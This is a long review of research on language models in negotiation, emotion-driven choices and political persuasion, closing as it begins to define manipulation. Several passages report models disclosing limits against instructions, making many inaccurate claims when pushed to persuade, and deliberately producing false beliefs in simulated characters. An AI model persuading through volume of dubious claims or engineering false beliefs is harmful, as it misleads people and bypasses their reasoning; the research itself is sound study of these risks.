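A similar contrast appears in a simpler negotiation over the price of a house. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, used an existing set of human negotiations in which the seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Neither knew the other's limit. The researchers had each of four small OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, play both sides of the same negotiation 100 times.

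The median human deal was $230,000, halfway between the seller's limit of $225,000 and the buyer's limit of $235,000. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini usually settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer all the gain. The other two models' median deals were $226,300 and $228,500. One reason is that three of the four models often revealed the seller's limit early, against their instructions. But models also settled near the seller's limit when they could exchange only numbers, so these disclosures are not the only cause.

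To compare how the two sides gave ground, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each negotiator's offers:

`offer in round x = d + b × tanh(a × x − c)`

Here d is the price around which the offers centre, b is half the distance the negotiator moves, a is how quickly they move and c sets when they do it. From a and the number of rounds, the researchers calculated a rigidity score:

`rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (size of a × number of rounds)`

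A negotiator who makes most concessions in a short burst and otherwise holds firm scores near 1, and one who concedes steadily scores near 0. Human buyers scored 0.64, compared with 0.11 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.01 for GPT-4.1 mini. Sellers' scores were much closer, at 0.72 for people and between 0.56 and 0.74 for the models. These scores are rough, and weaker evidence than the difference in final prices, because the negotiations lasted only five or six rounds and a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit almost any short series of offers.

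Shah and colleagues also changed the models' bargaining power by giving one side a better alternative or more time. This often didn't move the price, though it should have. With full details of the house, GPT-4.1 nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak, and GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000 in both cases. Such a simulation would be of little use for forecasting how a rival bid, for example, would change a deal. All four models were small, so larger ones may respond better.

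### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities has an advantage. If a car buyer badly wants quick delivery and the dealer hardly cares about it, the dealer can offer quick delivery in return for a higher price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use such knowledge. The study had no human negotiators.

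Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, bargained over ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery time, model, colour and warranty. Each side had its own randomly chosen weights for how much every term mattered, and the researchers scored the deals as follows:

`score = (value of the deal − value of walking away) / (value of the best possible deal − value of walking away)`

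A score of 0 means a side did no better than if it had walked away, and a score of 1 means it got everything it could want. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each row of the table covers 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13 |
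| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14 |

Informing the buyer made almost no difference to either side. Informing the seller helped the buyer and hurt the seller.

The scores cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, so they leave out the losses from failed ones. If each failure counts as 0, the uninformed seller averages 0.39 and the informed seller 0.31. The buyer averages about 0.56 whether or not the seller is informed, so the buyer's gain from facing an informed seller disappears.

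### Why the knowledge didn't help

The agents did take in the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to read the agents' written reasoning and check their beliefs about the other side. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers' beliefs were right more than 70 per cent of the time, though the prompt had told them the answer. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, so they could infer some of the other side's priorities from its offers.

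The agents were unable to use these beliefs to their advantage. For each new offer, Cosentino and colleagues measured whether the agent had moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, and whether it had also gained on its own main priorities. A good negotiator would do both. When the agents made a concession, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted, but buyers tended not to do the same for sellers.

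Sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior for nothing in return. The average price in those deals was within $1,000 of the average in deals where the buyer conceded instead.

The final price depended far more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. This looks like anchoring, but the study had no human negotiators, so it can't show whether people given the same lists would have been less influenced by the first price or traded concessions better.

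Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring both agents to name, before every offer, something to give and something to ask for in return. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 per cent and did not make the deals more efficient. Individual offers looked more like sensible trades, but one side's proposal often didn't fit with the other's.

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others believe and want, and to act on that knowledge. A test in which a model only has to describe someone's wishes measures whether it can work them out. These agents could pass such a test and still bargain badly, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can use what it knows about people.

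### Forecasting real negotiations

None of these bargaining studies tested forecasting directly. Researchers could do so by stopping a recorded negotiation between people partway through and asking a model to predict the next offer and the final price. Shapira and colleagues' games come closest to this test, but their players could only accept or refuse.

Such a test would need a strong baseline. In the house sale, the middle half of the human deals fell within a range of less than $2,000, so a forecaster who always said $230,000 would have been very accurate. The models that settled at $225,000 when playing both sides were off by half the distance between the two limits. But real negotiators rarely reveal their limits, so a forecaster would usually have to infer the midpoint from the offers. The baseline would then be a simple rule, such as predicting the midpoint of the latest two offers.

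## Decisions driven by emotion

In most tests of emotional decisions, researchers give a language model an emotion and check whether its choices change the way people's do. The changes often go in the right direction, but they tend to be too large when the prompt names the emotion. The main studies don't test whether models can predict what a particular angry or frightened person will do, which is harder.

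### How emotion changes people's choices

Two unpleasant emotions can have opposite effects on decisions. Lerner and Keltner found in 2001 that when people know the odds of a gamble, fear makes them take fewer risks and anger makes them take more. Tak and colleagues, who review the human research in *Sparks of Rationality*, report that later meta-analyses support this pattern, though its strength varies between tasks. Fear can also increase loss aversion, and sadness makes people less willing to wait for a larger payment.

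Sadness also changes how people respond to unfairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. People often reject low offers anyway, and Harlé and Sanfey found in 2007 that sad people reject unfair offers more often than happy or neutral people do. This need not be irrational, since someone who values fairness may prefer giving up the money to accepting an unfair split.

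Most of these effects come from incidental emotion, a feeling carried into a decision from an unrelated source. For example, sadness from a film has no bearing on whether to accept an offer of $3 out of $10. Emotion can also come from the decision itself, as when a low offer makes the responder angry. Acting on that kind of emotion is harder to call irrational, because it reflects something the person cares about in the choice.

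People are also poor at forecasting their own emotional choices. The economist George Loewenstein described a "hot–cold empathy gap", in which calm people underestimate how much anger, pain, hunger or craving will change what they do. A smoker who has just finished a cigarette may sincerely expect to refuse the next one. People's own forecasts are therefore a weak baseline for a model to beat. A digital twin may make the same mistake as the person it is based on if that person was calm when answering the surveys used to build it.

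### Two ways of adding an emotion

In January 2026, Tak and colleagues compared two ways of giving a model an incidental emotion. One puts it in the prompt, which tells the model to pretend to be a person feeling fear, for instance, and lists things such a person might say. The other never mentions the emotion. It changes the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers used labelled examples to find a direction v in these numbers that separates emotional text from neutral text. They then pushed the activations in that direction while the model answered:

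`new activations = old activations + β × v / (length of v)`

A larger β makes the push stronger.

The main test was a choice between a sure amount and a gamble whose expected value was 5 to 15 per cent higher or lower. Tak and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's choices:

`P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(τ × D + b)))`

Here D is the gamble's expected value minus the sure amount, τ measures how strongly the model responds to that difference, and b is its overall tendency to gamble. Suppose τ is 2 and b is 0. The model then takes 88 per cent of gambles worth $1 more than the sure amount and 12 per cent of those worth $1 less. If fear lowers b to −1, these figures fall to 73 and 5 per cent, so the model gambles less but still takes better gambles more often. If fear lowers b to −10, the model takes almost no gambles of either kind.

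### Extreme reactions to prompts

Without any added emotion, Qwen-3-4B followed expected value closely, but it almost never gambled when the prompt told it to be afraid. Changing its activations instead had smaller effects, and the model still gambled more as the expected value rose, which is closer to the human pattern. But these effects were less reliable, and some went in the wrong direction.

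| Task and emotion | People | Emotion in the prompt | Changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble with known odds, fear | Gamble less | Almost never gambles | Gambles somewhat less |
| Gamble with known odds, anger | Gamble more | Gambles even when expected value is lower | Gambles somewhat more |
| Known or unknown odds, sadness | Avoid unknown odds less | Avoids them slightly more | Avoids them less |
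| Welfare payments, anger | Give less | No clear change | Gives more |
| Welfare payments, sadness | Give more | No clear change | Gives more |

Prompted fear also made the model reject every coin toss with a possible loss, so Tak and colleagues could not estimate its loss aversion. In people, sadness can reverse the endowment effect. This could not be tested in Qwen because its endowment effect was already reversed with no added emotion. It asked $5.17 on average to sell an object and offered $7.89 to buy it.

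The model's written reasoning suggests why prompted emotions have such strong effects. It treats fear as an instruction to portray a frightened person. It then applies the popular theory that frightened people avoid risk and chooses the safe option, regardless of how afraid the person is or how good the gamble is. Peng and colleagues' digital twins also exaggerated prompted emotions, but less drastically.

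Changing the activations makes the reasoning itself sound frightened, but it doesn't always make the choice more human. In one example, the larger Qwen-3-8B was offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow. It wrote that it was shaking, misread the question as asking which option was worse, and repeated itself at length before choosing the $100. A frightened person might make the same choice, but the model may just have been confused. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that changing emotional activations in the same model also changed how accurately it reasoned, so a change in its choices doesn't always reflect a change in its preferences.

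Tak and colleagues got most of their results from one small model and compared them with published human patterns instead of testing new participants. Nobody knows what level of human fear a "medium" prompt corresponds to. Results also varied between models. When models answered without reasoning first, their choices often hardly depended on expected value, with or without an emotion.

### Paying to punish unfairness

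Liu, Dai and colleagues (*Outraged AI*, 2025) studied emotion that comes from the decision itself, and collected human choices for comparison. In each of 60 rounds, one player split 30 points with another, either equally or keeping up to 20. An observer with 10 points could then reduce the first player's earnings to zero by giving up a randomly set number of points, from 0 to 9. The observer gained no money by doing this and met new players in every round.

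The study compared 1,017 people with agents based on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent received the age, gender and psychological test scores of one participant.

All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, so if people punished 40 per cent of the time, o3-mini would punish 89 per cent of the time. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models behaved more as if they were following a rule, with a punishment rate that jumped as soon as the split was 16 to 14 and then stayed high. The price generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it cost more.

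The models' choices also followed their stated feelings more closely than people's choices did. After seeing each split, people and models rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Among unfair splits, the correlation between unpleasant feelings and punishment was 0.19 for people, 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for o3-mini. When punishment was expensive, emotion had less influence on people but more influence on these two reasoning models. A simulation based on these models would probably overestimate how often angry people act on their anger when it costs them something.

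Even so, the reasoning models were closer to people than the other two models were, and they took more account of the price, as people do. For gambles, reasoning had made the forecasts less human.

Liu and colleagues ran the game again without the emotion ratings to test whether stating a feeling affects the choice. Both people and models punished less. The researchers conclude that models use something like an emotional state when they decide. A simpler explanation is that after a model rates its feelings at −80, that number is in its context, and the model tends to give an answer consistent with it.

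### Emotion over a series of choices

Emotion may have different effects when people learn from repeated choices. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the four-deck card task that Li and colleagues had given to models and people. In a 2008 study by De Vries and colleagues, happy people improved sharply early in the game, while sad people improved more gradually.

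Ho and colleagues had each model write a short scene to evoke an emotion without naming it, then put the scene into the conversation before the game began. Across four fairly small models, the emotion made no significant difference on average. But each condition had only 18 games, so the comparison could reliably detect only a very large effect, of nearly one standard deviation.

Anger did affect some agents. When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had chosen badly in the first 20 rounds, anger made them less likely to recover in the next 20. Anger also made a simpler type of agent settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier when it was based on Qwen2.5-7B, but later when it was based on gpt-oss-20b. The researchers tested many combinations of model and agent, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

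These results and the prompted fear in Tak and colleagues' study suggest that a model's choices change most when the prompt states which emotion to act out. People seem to show the opposite pattern, since incidental emotions affect them more when they don't notice where the feeling came from. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks.

### What a forecast would require

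To predict a real person's emotional choice, a model would have to infer what the person is feeling and how strongly, then predict how much that feeling will change their choice. Fear, for example, makes some people very cautious and hardly affects others. In the three studies above, the models made their own choices instead of predicting a person's, and in two of them the researchers also supplied the emotion. A model could reproduce the average effect of anger perfectly and still be wrong about many angry people, so GPT-4's accurate forecasts of average effects in Lippert and colleagues' experiment on emotions are only weak evidence that it can predict individuals' choices.

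The human data from *Outraged AI* could support a direct test of how well language models predict these decisions. A conventional machine-learning program predicted 77 per cent of people's decisions from the split, the price and their own emotion ratings. Liu and colleagues used the program to work out what influenced the decisions, but its accuracy would also be a good baseline for a language model given the same information.

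Models can already infer some emotions from text. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) used 2,025 online conversations in which participants played a buyer and a seller arguing over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o's ratings of anger in the messages correlated at 0.54 with the frustration participants reported, compared with 0.29 for an older specialised model. In some cases, the emotions GPT-4o recognised accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in how participants felt about the outcome.

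Recognising frustration is useful because frustrated disputants are less likely to reach agreement. Overall, 19 per cent of the disputes ended without agreement, compared with 33 per cent for the most frustrated quarter and 6 per cent for the least frustrated quarter. But recognising anger in a finished conversation is easier than predicting, before it ends, whether someone will walk away.

A model's estimates of emotion can also depend on the person's social group. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) asked models to rate how strongly someone had felt an emotion. The ratings were higher when the person had the same race, nationality or religion as the persona assigned to the model. People show a similar bias in empathy, but this bias would make a model used for forecasting misjudge some groups' feelings.

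### Simulated disputes

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) had four models act out the jersey dispute 250 times each and compared the results with 248 of the human conversations. The models expressed more anger than people did. On a measure of anger over the whole conversation, people averaged 0.29, GPT-4.1 about 0.47 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 0.65. Anger also varied less between simulated disputes than between human ones.

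A simulated argument can look realistic and still end unrealistically. Claude used threats, facts and proposals in much the same proportions as people did, but it almost never walked away, while Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away 53 per cent of the time. Of the human disputes in the full collection, 19 per cent ended without agreement.

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personality affects disputants simulated by language models as it does people. People with high neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, were less likely to accept an offer, and people arguing with them were more likely to. These are probably the same finding, because when one side accepts the final offer, the other doesn't. None of the three models showed it. In all three, more agreeable disputants got worse deals, a pattern that was not significant among people.

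The human disputes were role-play, though the researchers designed the scenario to provoke strong emotions. People arguing over their own money, or with someone they know, may behave differently.

### Panic selling and craving

Panic selling would make a good test because it can be costly and leaves a record. The closest experiments measure prices but not fear. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets in which 20 copies of a model traded an asset with a true value of 14 units. They also ran 19 markets with human traders under the same rules, where the average price was typically about 21 units from the true value. The gap was less than 1 unit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Only some models, such as Grok-2, produced a bubble and then a crash, and these were much smaller than in the human markets.

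Later evidence is less clear. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that simulated traders expected recent price trends to continue and showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Their markets reproduced several patterns from experiments with people, and changing the prompts could make bubbles larger or smaller. But traders who expect a rising price to keep rising can create a bubble without any emotion, so a realistic bubble is not evidence that a model can simulate panic.

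In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), trading agents did not sell stocks in response to bad headlines. This was sensible, because those stocks went on to beat the market index, but an agent that does not react to bad news would be poor at predicting what frightened investors will do.

Research on craving is even further from predicting what someone will choose. *RETRACE* (2026) estimates craving in people with opioid addiction from wearable sensors, and uses GPT-4o only to annotate their written accounts of their lives. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) tests whether models can predict how young smokers rate messages about quitting, including how much each message would help with a craving. If the smokers were not craving a cigarette when they answered, their ratings may contain the error Loewenstein described.

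### Real and hypothetical stakes

Losing real money can provoke feelings that imagining the loss does not, but the people in these experiments had little money at stake. In *Outraged AI*, someone who never punished would have earned 6 yuan over all 60 rounds, less than a US dollar. In the jersey disputes, the largest bonus was $3.

For a model, the stakes are always imaginary, and describing them differently has mixed effects. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) measures how consistent models' choices are with a stable set of preferences. Removing the payment rules from the prompt barely changed GPT's consistency. Multiplying the stakes by 10, 100 or 1,000 made Qwen's choices less consistent.

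*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares people giving away real money with models giving away imaginary money. In the human study, participants could give up to 30 cents to someone who had been asked who was more likely to be a doctor, a man or a woman who performed surgery. They gave less to someone who chose the man than to someone who said both were equally likely. Claude gave nothing to the first and 15 cents to the second. GPT-4o gave them almost the same amount, 14 and 15 cents.

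This comparison can't isolate the effect of real money, because the people and the models differ in many other ways. A better test would have the same people choose once for imaginary money and once for real money, and have a model predict how their choices change.

### Possible explanations

These errors may arise because models learn about emotion from text that people wrote after they had calmed down. Some indirect evidence points to a problem of this kind. Yechiam and Tarabeih found that GPT-4o's loss aversion shifted to match whichever research abstract it had just been given, so models readily reproduce written accounts. Models prompted to feel fear also behave much like a simplified textbook description of it. Prompting them to feel sad had the wrong effect on choices with unknown odds, where the human finding is probably less well known.

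Language models may mispredict emotional decisions because written accounts make emotions look simpler and stronger than they usually are. Calm training text seems to be the wrong explanation, since simulated disputants were angrier than real ones and people write plenty of text while furious. None of these studies varied the training text, so this remains a guess.

Companies train models to be helpful and correct, and there is better evidence that this training plays a part, though little of that evidence concerns emotion. Binz and colleagues found that such training makes models slightly worse at predicting human choices. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn that punishing unfairness is the correct answer, which fits the jump in punishment at a split of 16 to 14.

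Tak and colleagues suggest that helpfulness also explains Qwen's low selling prices, because a helpful model may set a fair price instead of the highest one it can get. They also tested whether the model treats selling as getting rid of something unwanted. Its selling price was $3.84 for an object that its owner wanted to get rid of, and $4.13 for a gift that someone else wanted to buy. Both were far below the $7.89 it would pay, so this can't explain most of the gap. Helpfulness, however, doesn't fit Gemini's high walk-away rate.

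Models also lack a body, so they don't have the racing heart or tense muscles that come with strong emotion. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models understand other people's feelings well but score below people on tests of sharing those feelings. However, forecasting mainly requires understanding, and a model's answers about sharing feelings may reflect how its developers trained it to describe itself.

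The card task also supports this explanation only weakly. An influential theory held that bodily signals guide people towards the better decks, but Ho and colleagues cite later research in which these signals often accompany or follow people's knowledge of the decks. Language models learn to choose the better decks without any such signals.

Calm people mispredict what they will do when upset, so having a body isn't enough to forecast emotional decisions. They lack access to their later emotional state. A model that received someone's heart rate or most recent messages at the moment of decision might therefore predict the choice better than the person did in advance.

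## Whether predicting people helps a model persuade them

In experiments so far, language models have persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, while finding out very little about them. Predicting which replies people in general will find convincing has helped more than using details about a particular person, which has added little.

### A game that depends on knowing the target

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game designed to test whether persuasion requires theory of mind. A persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. In one version, the proposals affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to an increase in each.

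The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target is missing four of them. The researchers set up the effects so that a persuader can fail by revealing too little or too much:

- With its starting information, the target prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want, such as C.
- If it learns two particular facts, it switches to the persuader's choice, A.
- If it learns everything, it prefers B.

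For example, the persuader might win by revealing that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C makes the models less safe. But if the persuader also reveals that B increases both speed and trust, the target chooses B.

The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the revealed condition, but has to ask about this or infer it in the hidden condition. The table shows how often persuaders won against three kinds of target.

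| Target | Persuader | Hidden (per cent) | Revealed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29 | 22 |
| Program | o3 | 6 | 65 |
| People with assigned values | People | 34 | 35 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51 | 66 |
| People with their own values | People | 37 | 54 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43 | 94 |

The program answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. It changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its values, so rhetoric had no effect on it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well at persuading the program when it had access to those values, and no better than chance when it didn't.

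Chance is well below one in three here, because the persuader has to reveal two of the nine facts and avoid two others. For a persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the probability of winning is:

`P(win) = (7/9)^n × (1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n)`

The formula's success rate for random choices is highest when n is 6, at 7.5 per cent. In hidden games against the program, o3 revealed 5.3 facts on average and won 6 per cent of games, close to the formula's rate for random choices. People revealed 2.5 facts on average. Revealing two or three facts at random would have won between 2 and 5 per cent of games, but people won 29 per cent. They also asked more questions about the program's knowledge and preferences, 6.1 per game compared with o3's 4.7.

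### Why people were easier to persuade

With human targets, o3 won more often than human persuaders in every condition, though the difference was statistically significant only when the targets' values were revealed. It still won about half of the hidden games, although it asked about the target's knowledge or values roughly once every two games.

The model o3 rarely won by finding the right two facts. Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after the same conversations. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51 per cent of the human targets, but it would have persuaded the program only 2 per cent of the time with the same information.

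The people who switched were not necessarily irrational. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its original choice, while people may have been willing to switch as a favour to the persuader. In 19 per cent of the games with assigned values, people ended up with a better proposal for themselves than the program would have chosen, and they never ended up with a worse one. But few seem to have found the best proposal, since targets earned a $1 bonus for choosing it and their average bonus was $0.09.

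Human targets also volunteered information, so o3 did not have to ask for it. When these targets used their own values, a persuader could also try to change those values. In one conversation, o3 seemed to do this by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

### Can persuasion and theory of mind come apart?

Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without first working out what they know and want. Their results support this, but they don't show that such information is useless. Across both experiments with human targets, o3 won about 48 per cent of games when this information was hidden and 75 per cent when it was revealed. The improvement was statistically significant only when people used their own values, and even that result depended on which games the researchers excluded. Still, it suggests that the information may help a model that can already persuade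 without it.

The 6 per cent score also doesn't show that o3 can't reason about other minds. When o3 could see the program's values, it was about three times as good as people at working out which facts would change the program's choice. It mainly struggled to find out those values. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may instead have had trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of what it had learned. A model trained on cooperative conversations may also do badly with a partner that volunteers no information. By contrast, the bargaining agents in Cosentino and colleagues' study knew the other side's priorities but failed to use them.

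The results with human targets come from few games, and the 94 per cent success rate comes from only 18. The researchers excluded more than half of the games they ran with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the target's values. The study also tested only one model, released in April 2025. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind* (2025), an earlier study with the same game, found a similar weakness in OpenAI's o1-preview, but newer models may be better at asking questions.

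Some evidence also suggests that modelling the target helps. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) trained a small model to consider likely objections to its argument, while a separate component predicted how much its opponent agreed with each objection. The trained model was more persuasive than much larger models, including GPT-4o. However, the opponents were language models, which may not respond to arguments as people do.

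### Changing beliefs without conversation

A model can also change what someone believes by controlling what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce particular beliefs in simulated characters by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. For example, a model can make Sally wrongly believe that a marble is in a basket by letting her see it there, sending her out and then moving it to a box. Harder tasks involved one character's beliefs about another's beliefs.

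Six models each attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people completed the same set between them. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the tasks involving false beliefs and was the only model to beat the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 48 per cent.

The researchers also turned each task into a story and asked the models what the characters believed. Most of the models were better at identifying false beliefs than at producing them. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly for 81 to 84 per cent of the stories about false beliefs, but produced those beliefs in only 34 to 48 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5 was about equally good at both.

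People and models produced true beliefs more easily than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this encouraging for safety, though the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. The characters went wherever the model sent them and had no hidden values to discover. The task therefore resembles Moore and colleagues' revealed condition, in which o3 had already done well. It does not show whether GPT-5 could find out what a real person believes.

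### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of political persuasion by language models, separately measured several factors that might affect persuasion. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is how much the conversation changed final agreement, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

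| Change to the model | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |

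The figure for computing power is projected from the trend across models. The training that developers add afterwards can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether prediction helps persuasion by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's opinions would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning models on successful conversations had no significant effect. Commercial models gained less from the predictions, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar.

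Personal information helped much less. The researchers put each person's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, and also used demographic and political details in training and in choosing replies. No method added more than 1 point, and the average gain of 0.43 points made the models about 5 per cent more persuasive. People may respond in much the same way to the same arguments, which would leave little to gain from tailoring. Or models may be poor at predicting how individuals differ, as the digital twins were.

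### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive models and prompts generally produced the largest number of factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which asks about the listener's experiences, both depend on understanding the listener. Both methods did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

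In the open models, choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, so the predictions probably also reflected other qualities of a good reply.

Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

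The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### Studies that seemed to show a benefit from personal data

The best-known evidence for personalised persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human opponent.

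That figure compares GPT-4 with people who had no personal data, so it combines the benefit of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 per cent higher than a human opponent's, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.812 / 1.219) gives the benefit of the data itself, about 49 per cent higher odds.

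The original article reported that this benefit was statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues said in an *Author Correction* in September 2026 that this was a calculation error. The corrected range runs from 2.9 per cent lower odds to 127.6 per cent higher, so the study can't establish whether the personal data helped. The range is consistent with a small benefit like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

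The true benefit may also have differed between the two studies, because GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of a timed debate, whereas Hackenburg's models could make dozens of claims. Choosing the right argument may matter more when a model can make only one. Salvi and colleagues suspect that personal data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, since the data didn't noticeably change the model's writing style.

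Other results are mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched people's psychological profiles. But in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) say that tailoring political messages to demographics made no difference in their own earlier experiment, though they caution that other models or methods might do better.

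Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A persuader with poor predictions about individuals could therefore do better with generic appeals.

### Newer models against expert persuaders

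In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, against elite debaters and professional canvassers. The models shifted political opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, who included four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

Claude Opus 4.6 was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to give away real money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

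Among people surveyed again, usually about ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly human speed and length, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. They were then no more persuasive than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool. Matching champion debaters is still impressive, but it isn't evidence that the models understood their listeners better.

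Focusing on the listener didn't give the human persuaders an advantage either. For 71 per cent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based mainly on facts.

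## What more accurate prediction would add to manipulation risk

Better forecasts of people's choices would mainly help a manipulator pick the most effective message from many. For a single political advert, the gain would probably be small in absolute terms. Researchers know less about chatbots that learn from users' reactions. These chatbots can learn to treat vulnerable people differently without making any explicit forecast.

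### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons to weigh for themselves. Manipulation bypasses their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

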